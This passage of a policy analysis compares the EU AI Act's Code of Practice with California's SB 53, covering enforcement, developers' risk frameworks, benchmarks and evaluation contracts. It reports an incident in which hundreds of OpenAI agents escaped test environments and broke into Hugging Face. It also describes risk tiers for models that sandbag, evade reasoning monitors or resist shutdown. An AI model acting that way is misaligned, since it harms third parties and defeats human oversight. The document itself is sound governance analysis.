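The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. A single violation would cost a company of that size very little, though several could add up.

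The Commission can also demand access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power to take a model off the market.

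The European Commission can fine companies for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the Code. If a signatory failed to set risk tiers for CBRN, the Commission could investigate whether it had assessed and mitigated the risk by other means. Companies that never signed face the same maximum fine. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

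EU legislators can also act directly against a harm that isn't one of the four specified risks, and more severely than the Code does. Non-consensual intimate images are only an example in Appendix 1.1, like concentration of power. But since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers systems and not the underlying models, so it doesn't restore the harm to the Code's required list.

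### What authorities have enforced so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had asked many questions but had not announced a fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

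Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used external experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was studying the answers. Both questions correspond to duties in the Code, but neither is about a particular risk.

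The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents worked together during a test to break into Hugging Face. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

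Under the Code, a developer must report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack only if someone had been hurt or the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It's less certain how far the EU rules cover a model still in testing. Some lawyers think they apply only to models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The companies may challenge that interpretation in court.

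Formal investigations could begin in December or January, and the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment, according to anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg and cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

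California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also refers to monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws". That wording is too broad to show that the investigation is enforcement of SB 53, and no penalty under that law appears to be public.

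The European questions about incidents concern loss of control and cyber offence, which are both specified risks. But officials would probably have investigated agents that broke into other companies' computers even if the Code had listed neither. The list's influence would be clearer if the Commission challenged a developer's CBRN tiers before any harm had occurred. If the Commission challenged a developer's decision to drop an unlisted risk, that would show that its interest extends beyond the list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names "threats to fundamental rights" beside the four specified risks, which suggests that officials may be open to making such a challenge, although a public notice does not change what the Code requires.

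The AI Office may also lack the staff to examine many assessments closely. The chairs' statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team that implements the Act. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office has to choose, it may focus on checking whether a developer has completed the required steps for the four named risks, because that is easier than judging whether the developer was right to reject a fifth.

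### Which design gives a listed risk more resources

On paper, the Code does much more than SB 53 to secure a developer's resources for a listed risk. The head of a company's CBRN testing can cite provisions that call for qualified staff, computing time, about four weeks of work and outside evaluators, and that bar release until the company has found the risk acceptable. Measure 8.2 also requires senior management to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risks. Under SB 53, the head of testing can cite only what the company has promised in its own framework.

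The Code's demands on developers are limited because "adequate" and "appropriate" don't specify a budget, and because a developer can leave the Code, though not the Act. SB 53 binds every large developer, including any that refused to sign the Code, and could be more demanding for a company that had made detailed promises and then wanted to cut its testing. But SB 53 would protect testing the company had already chosen to do, while the Code can require testing it would not have chosen.

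Under the Code, listing a risk as required matters most at the identification stage. The ban on alternative criteria matters less, because a developer that accepts an unlisted risk as systemic has to do most of the same work. A researcher who wants a company to study concentration of power must first persuade it that the risk is systemic. Agreeing would commit the company to evaluations, external testing and a new condition for release, so it has a financial reason to refuse. It has no such reason with CBRN, because that risk is on the required list and the company can't avoid the costs.

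## How developers' safety frameworks and tests changed

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. Thirteen months later, it listed harmful manipulation in the document it wrote to comply with the EU Code and California's SB 53. The Code is the likely reason, because it requires signatories to assess manipulation and SB 53 does not. But OpenAI set no risk tiers for manipulation, and it mostly reused the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks that it had published before the Code was final. The evidence that the rules changed what OpenAI wrote is clearer than the evidence that they changed what it tested.

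### OpenAI's categories before and after the Code

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, the company divides dangerous capabilities into "tracked" and "research" categories. It tests for tracked capabilities before each major release and prepares safeguards for them. For research categories, it mainly promises to develop better threat models and tests. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

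- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

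Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research.

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, according to the technology vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. OpenAI kept its earlier framework, which it says "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The table compares these two frameworks with OpenAI's 2023 trial framework and METR's August 2025 example.

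| Risk | OpenAI, December 2023 (trial) | OpenAI, April 2025 | METR's example, August 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked, with two thresholds | One tier | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research category | Left out of the tier | No tiers; further research |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Tracked, with two thresholds | One tier | Three tiers |
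| Automated AI research | Part of "model autonomy" | Tracked, with two thresholds | One tier, under loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | "Model autonomy" | Research categories | One tier, for sabotage | Three tiers, described as exploratory |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Named, but without a tier | Named, but without tiers |

OpenAI kept its 2025 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons almost word for word but renamed them. "High" became Tier 2, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. "Critical" became Tier 3, at which it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI's top cyber threshold is also unchanged. OpenAI added a Tier 1 below these levels, but it had removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because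 they played no part in its work, so the new tier may not have changed much in practice.

The Code's CBRN label covers nuclear and radiological weapons, but it does not seem to have led OpenAI to develop tiers for them. In 2025 the company moved both into its research categories. It argued that much of the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It repeats this reasoning in the 2026 document. METR also left both out of its example tier, because it judged that a radiological weapon would probably kill relatively few people and that an AI model could not overcome the difficulty of acquiring nuclear material. The Code treats CBRN as one risk, so tiers for chemical and biological weapons may be enough to comply.

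OpenAI adopted SB 53's much lower minimum for harm. Its 2026 definition includes the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas its 2025 minimum was thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 definition doesn't mention the serious injuries that the statute counts together with deaths, but it isn't exhaustive. Although the minimum for harm fell, the company's upper-tier thresholds for weapons hardly changed.

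The legal categories had a more visible effect on how developers handle loss of control. In 2025 OpenAI had no measurable thresholds for a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, undermines its safeguards or replicates on its own. In 2026 it published three tiers that combine autonomy with deception. A Tier 2 model can match an expert on long projects and reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, so it probably prompted OpenAI to write them. Still, the company calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, which it was already tracking in 2025.

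The law's influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's procedures. OpenAI now decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, says the company has strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework. This is OpenAI's own account of its compliance, from its global affairs section. The Code normally requires independent evaluators, but in the May document OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input.

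### Harmful manipulation as a test of steering

Manipulation is a better test than weapons or cyber offence of whether laws and codes steer safety work. Developers were already testing for weapons and cyber offence, but they disagreed about whether manipulation belonged in a safety framework.

The third draft of the Code kept manipulation on the required list in March 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five weeks later, so the prospect of a legal duty was not enough to keep it there. The company believed that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. It also judged that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which covered only severe harms. It said it would continue to study persuasion, prohibit political campaigning with its tools and investigate influence operations.

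An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that he thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The same persuasive skill can be used in a vaccination campaign or a fraud, so a tester has to judge the purpose and the method as well as the model's ability.

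In its 2026 document, OpenAI restored manipulation as a category but kept much of its earlier view. For cyber, CBRN and loss of control, the document estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and includes a table of tiers under each heading. The manipulation heading has three sentences. OpenAI says it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

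OpenAI has publicly described its approach to manipulation as exploratory. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires evaluations, estimates and measurable tiers for all four specified risks. The published text is a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail. But if it had finished tiers for manipulation, it would have little reason to call its approach exploratory.

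OpenAI also describes the risk more narrowly than the Code does. The Code covers distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI mentions only behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A model that misled a finance minister over several private conversations would fit the Code's definition but none of OpenAI's examples. The narrower description suits the company's preference for monitoring, because a campaign that uses many accounts leaves more traces than one private conversation.

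California's SB 53 may have given OpenAI another reason to promise little on manipulation. The law does not cover that risk, but it makes published promises enforceable, so a precise commitment might expose the company to a penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI published detailed tiers for the other three risks.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, by contrast added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* reports the addition but wrongly attributes the framework to OpenAI. The article also quotes the announcement as covering models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The Code uses the same three verbs, in the same order, to define loss of control,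 and it calls its fourth specified risk "harmful manipulation".

DeepMind's drafters had probably read the Code, which Google signed, but the shared wording doesn't show that they would otherwise have left manipulation out. In a March post, Google DeepMind (2026) says that earlier research had already drawn its distinction between beneficial persuasion and harmful manipulation. For example, a model that gives someone accurate facts for a healthcare decision is using beneficial persuasion, while one that uses fear to push them into a harmful decision is manipulating them.

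The post describes an evaluation framework that DeepMind built on this distinction. The framework partly answers the objection that manipulation is too vague to test, because evaluators can examine the methods a model uses and whether people end up making harmful choices. But DeepMind defines the risk in terms of individuals, while the Code focuses on large populations and powerful decision-makers. A model might be able to frighten one person into refusing treatment but not to sway an election, or the reverse.

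Experiments on manipulation have also found significant differences between regions, so a developer that tests only on people in one country can't assume that its results hold across the EU. How often a model tries to manipulate people does not consistently predict how often it succeeds, so a developer would have to measure both and then estimate the effect on a whole population.

Google and OpenAI both signed the Code and have the same duty to assess manipulation, so the duty alone can't explain why DeepMind built a way to measure manipulation while OpenAI argued for monitoring. The Code was probably enough to make OpenAI name the category, but the amount of testing depended on each company's own view of the problem and perhaps on the researchers it already had. Interest in manipulation also extends beyond the Code's signatories. Evaluators in China test models for persuasion and manipulation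 alongside cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication.

If Meta tested its models for manipulation, that would not show what developers do without the Code, even though Meta refused to sign it. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, reports that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign, so Meta also has a reason to pay attention to the four risks.

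Evaluators had trouble with manipulation too. In its August 2025 example, METR gave cyber offence a measurable tier, which a model reaches when it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, METR left a bracketed note telling developers to define a tier. It did write tiers for chemical and biological weapons, AI research and sabotage, which suggests that the difficulty was specific to manipulation and not caused by METR writing the document quickly.

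METR revised the example in November 2025 to cover SB 53, marking which passages came from the Code, which from the California law and which from neither. It said the result did not represent what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements". This is an unusually direct acknowledgement that law shaped a framework, though only a template one. In the August version, the imaginary developer planned to review further risks, such as concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. In November, METR cut the examples from that passage, leaving only the Code's five broad types of risk, but kept the four specified risks in full.

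### What the Signatory Taskforce has discussed

In February 2026, the AI Office set up a taskforce, which it chairs, to help signatories apply the Code consistently. There were 29 signatories at the time, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce would be an obvious place to agree on how to evaluate manipulation, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* does not mention the subject in its account of the 17 July meeting.

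Under one agenda item, the AI Office explained how developers could use data on what people do with a model after release, both to monitor it and to assess systemic risks. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that such data can contribute to several steps of the assessment under Measure 3.5, the Code's rule on monitoring after release. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that monitoring is valuable for manipulation. But according to CADE, the office sees usage data as a complement to testing before release, whereas OpenAI would rely more on monitoring than on such tests.

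The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a more dangerous model because a competitor has already released an unsafe one. OpenAI's 2025 framework has such a clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The AI Office told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

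Such a clause could weaken protection against a risk that remains on the list. Two competitors could each cite the other's conduct to justify weaker protection. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that kind of race, but the company itself would judge whether they were met. The office's warning applies to clauses for any of the four specified risks, so it may matter more for safety than an agreement on how to test one of them.

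### Testing that came before the rules

Developers were testing whether their models could help create biological weapons before either law required it. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes tests covering five stages of creating a biological threat: developing the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. They measure, for example, whether a model can help someone fix problems in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI refers readers to its earlier reports on the o1 and Operator models for details, so it was running such tests before the Code was final and before SB 53 was enacted.

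By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a model with added safeguards after deciding, as a precaution, that it might have reached the company's own threshold for biological risk. When METR needed a threshold for biological risk that month, it pointed to these three models, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The EU's duties had then been in force for less than two weeks, and Governor Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. The companies could have been preparing for the EU's Code of Practice, whose first draft appeared in November 2024, but OpenAI had been tracking chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks since 2023.

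OpenAI's treatment of automated AI research is stronger evidence that companies sometimes follow their own priorities. In December 2024, the Code's chairs folded this risk into a broader category. Four months later, OpenAI split it from "model autonomy" and made it a separate tracked category. A model would reach the High threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It would reach the Critical threshold if it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI would also infer this if a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months. OpenAI was concerned that progress could become too fast for it to spot new risks and keep control of the system.

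The case is partly tied to the Code, whose definition of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other models. METR used that wording to put a tier for AI research under loss of control. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. OpenAI's compliance document also moves AI research under loss of control. A developer that already had tests for automated research could therefore present them as compliance with the Code without running new ones.

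The AI Office is evidently following the automation of AI research too, even though the Code has no separate category for it. At a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, the Office presented a review of recent technical developments that covered this automation along with capabilities and incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Companies also borrow from each other. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping inform its five criteria, and says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Several companies could therefore have ended up with similar categories by imitation, without any legal pressure.

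### How outside researchers graded the frameworks

In December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

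Scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion. Even that company would score only 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
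| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks tended to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and had no process for detecting new threats. SB 53 can't have caused this because it was not yet in force, and many of the frameworks were probably shaped more by the voluntary commitments made in Seoul than by the Code. It therefore seems that companies were already working from a short list of risks before the laws.

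Companies did not always treat listed risks thoroughly either. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were still very underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research questions instead of specific measures. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers thought could weaken standards across the industry.

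The grades measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they did, and they reflect whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Scoring also required subjective judgement. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the risk management framework from which the team took its criteria, so the team was partly grading companies against its own standard. A low score could mean that a company manages risk badly, or that it manages risk differently from a nuclear operator. The comparisons between companies are more reliable than the absolute scores because the study applied the same criteria to every framework.

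Some commitments had weakened over time. The researchers warned that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes or the reasons for them. OpenAI published a change log in April 2025, but its explanations varied in quality. For nuclear weapons, it named specific obstacles that an expert could dispute, such as classified information and scarce materials. For persuasion, it said the risks did not fit its criteria and referred to its definition of severe harm. It gave no evidence about how much harm a persuasive model could do, which left a reader who thought AI could decide a close election with little specific reasoning to dispute.

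Under METR's example framework, the developer publishes the risks it considered for each model and its reasons for including or excluding each one. SB 53's rule on revisions is narrower. It would require OpenAI to explain publicly why it had dropped a category from its 2026 document, but not why it had never included a particular risk.

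## Where evaluation and research money goes

In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million for outside help in testing AI models and divided most of it among the Code's four specified risks. This is the clearest case of funding that follows legal categories. But the British government, which the Code does not bind, was already paying for similar tests. A study of American pathogen research also suggests that extra money for a listed danger can buy less research than one would expect from the amount.

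Developers' own budgets would be better evidence, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires companies to publish what they spend on each risk. A company that volunteered these figures would have to decide how to divide the cost of work that applies to more than one risk. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a server and keep working there unsupervised is relevant to both cyber offence and loss of control.

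Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence of spending. Counting the questions in public tests shows which dangers anyone can check cheaply, but not how much the tests cost, since one laboratory study with volunteers could cost more than thousands of multiple-choice questions. Government contracts list amounts, dates and reasons, but cover only government spending. Researchers can also compare the number of published papers with their funding, which measures output but not whether the work made anyone safer.

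### What public benchmarks tested in 2025

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. In August 2025, a month after the Code appeared, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) classified 194,955 questions from six benchmarks using the Code's lists of 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (how it tends to behave). More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of the rest came from BBQ, a test of social bias.

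The researchers first labelled 597 questions by hand, then compared three language models' labels with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched theirs most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used that model to label the full set.

On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Reliability accounted for 31.2 percent and discriminatory bias for 17.2 percent. The shares total more than 100 percent because one question can have several labels. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

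Prandi and colleagues then used their own judgement to group the labels under the Code's four risks, because the Code does not say which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk.

| Specified systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most directly relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
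| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The figure for manipulation is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from questions on hallucination and bias, and the study counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, even though getting a chemistry question wrong, for example, is not manipulation. The figure for loss of control is also too high, because 813 of the 844 questions are about misalignment with human values, and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

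These results are a useful baseline because researchers wrote all six benchmarks before the Code was final. The results don't cover developers' private testing. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo.

The choice of benchmarks also made the gaps look larger. The researchers reviewed five developers' public documents and found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They did not include these tests among the six. They also left out coding benchmarks, which they judged to have little direct relevance to safety, although coding skill matters for cyber offence and for automated AI research.

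Hugging Face objected in 2024 that the EU's list of risks favoured remote dangers over everyday failures. But nearly all the questions in the public benchmarks that companies cited most often already covered everyday failures. If the Code leads researchers to write more public tests for weapons or loss of control, those tests will fill a gap, at least at first.

### A dashboard organised by the four risks

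By September 2026, one group of researchers had organised a public safety index around the Code's categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the index, a website that grades 18 models on each of the four specified risks using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks.

To sort the benchmarks, the team linked each one to particular harms, using an MIT catalogue of AI risks, and then linked those harms to the four risks. They kept the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence. They say that experts could reasonably disagree with these choices and that some risks are better covered than others.

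The team scores models on the original test items for comparison but leaves those results out of the grades, because the items may have been in the models' training data. To grade models, it changes the wording, tone or framing of each request, or asks the model to reconsider. It also places the request in a simulated work setting, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to complete a task. When the team counts only a model's worst response to each item, scores fall by 14 to 37 points.

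Manipulation is the hardest of the four risks to test in this way. A human rater judged that 83 percent of a sample of altered items kept the original harm, and manipulation items did so least often. Anthropic's models score 85.7 out of 100 on CBRN but 59.8 on manipulation, and OpenAI's show a similar gap. The models may handle manipulation less safely, but the tests for the two risks differ, so the gap could also come from harder or less precise test items.

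Emmerson and colleagues took their four headings from the Code, so it clearly shaped how they organised their work. It is less clear that the Code led anyone to write new tests, because the team collected benchmarks that other researchers had built for various purposes. A comparison with *Bench-2-CoP* cannot show a trend either, because Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly used, while the dashboard's team chose them for their relevance to the four risks.

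A public grade could still influence later work. The dashboard gives each developer an overall score for "systemic risk", but it has no separate row for discrimination or concentration of power. A company seeking a better score would have reason to improve on the four risks but no similar reason to study the others. Readers may also miss what the score leaves out. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not.

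### Contracts that cite the AI Act

The European Commission's tender for outside technical help is much stronger evidence of steering, because the Commission gave the law as its reason for spending the money. The tender notice cites Articles 89 and 92 of the AI Act, which let the AI Office monitor compliance and evaluate models, and Article 93, which lets the Commission require safeguards or restrict a model.

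The tender was open by 2 May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that bids were due on 25 August and that the money came from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9,080,000, in six lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the sums for the five lots that deal with particular risks. If these figures are right, about €1.1 million was left for the sixth lot, which pays for software and methods to test AI agents.

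| Subject | Buyer | Sum | AI law cited in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | European Commission | €1.8 million | AI Act |
| Cyber offence | European Commission | €2 million | AI Act |
| Loss of control | European Commission | €1.8 million | AI Act |
| Harmful manipulation | European Commission | €1.2 million | AI Act |
| Sociotechnical risks | European Commission | €1.2 million | AI Act |
| Software for testing AI agents | European Commission | About €1.1 million | AI Act |
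| Dangerous capabilities, with no breakdown by risk | UK government | £2.3 million | None |
| Cyber and autonomous capabilities | UK government | £5 million | None |

The first four lots of the Commission's tender cover the four risks on the Code chairs' required list, in the same order. The chairs had cut the list to those four in March. The Commission opened the tender about two months before the final Code came out, so it can't have taken the headings from the final text. Together the four lots were worth €6.8 million, three-quarters of the tender's total.

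The AI Office also commissioned work outside the four risks through the fifth lot, which covers sociotechnical risks. BABL AI describes these as including societal disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had earlier helped the office prepare the Code, won the lot and will develop risk models and evaluations to support enforcement of the Act. The lot was worth as much as the one for manipulation, which is one of the four required risks. But it has to cover many different harms, so each may get much less attention than manipulation does.

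The contracts could also affect how strictly the office judges developers. Contractors hold workshops with the office to produce scenarios and thresholds for each risk. They also build tests that only the Commission can use, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and can carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request. The Code lets developers set their own risk tiers, and the contractors' thresholds would give the office something to compare those tiers with. For a risk without a contract, the office would have to rely more on the developer's account.

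A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says the work will last three years and names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Spread evenly over three years, €1.8 million is €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. That would support a small team of specialists but is unlikely to change the direction of a research field.

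The tender meets much of the test for steering. Without the AI Act, the AI Office would have had no enforcement powers for the tender to support, and the legal categories seem to have determined how it divided most of the money. The contracts don't show how much of the work is new. FAR.AI and SecureBio already specialised in testing AI models, so some of their staff might otherwise have done similar work for another client.

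### Contracts that match the list without citing it

A government may buy much of this work without such a law, as British contracts show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT was already looking into AI and cyberattacks in 2023, when it sought the study described in its *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023).

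In October 2024, a month before the first draft of the Code, AISI awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The contract ended in March 2025. In a notice about the award, DSIT (2025) said the institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The notice does not break down the funding by risk.

AISI then hired Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. They signed the contract on 1 July 2025, nine days before the Commission published the Code. DSIT's contract notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), values the work at £5 million, twice the initial estimate. It states that the purpose is to inform decision-makers about AI security risks and ways to reduce them, and it doesn't mention the AI Act or the Code.

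The two contracts total £7.3 million, not far below the whole EU tender. They match the Code's categories, especially cyber offence and loss of control, but AISI gave its own reasons for them. Its officials may have read the EU's drafts, and British ministers had helped to write some of the same categories into the Bletchley and Seoul statements. Even so, the contracts are better evidence of a shared concern with national security than of the Code's influence.

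This comparison makes it harder to credit the AI Act with all the money in the EU tender. A European institute without enforcement powers might well have paid for tests of cyberattacks and autonomous models, as AISI did. The case for the law's influence is stronger for manipulation and sociotechnical risks, which appear in neither British notice. AISI may still have funded tests for those risks, since its evaluation fund could have paid for many kinds of tests.

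The US government has also funded biological threat evaluations. SecureBio (2026) describes its part in the EU consortium hired by the Commission as its second major government contract for this work, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Code normally requires developers to use outside evaluators, and the contracts give some evidence of how many are available. AISI received 18 bids for its £5 million contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. A developer would find it hard to argue that nobody offers this kind of testing, although we can't tell from the number of bids how many bidders were good.

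In biology, the same specialists work for both developers and regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic have used SecureBio's tests, and SecureBio now helps American and European officials assess models. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but if a test misses a way of making a weapon, both the developer and the regulator could miss it. A regulator that paid for a second, independent set of tests would have some protection against this.

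These contracts don't show whether charitable funders followed the same risk categories. Good evidence that they did would be a grant that the funder justified by citing the new duties, or a foundation whose funding for listed risks grew faster than its funding for unlisted ones after the drafts were published.

### What happened after the United States listed dangerous pathogens

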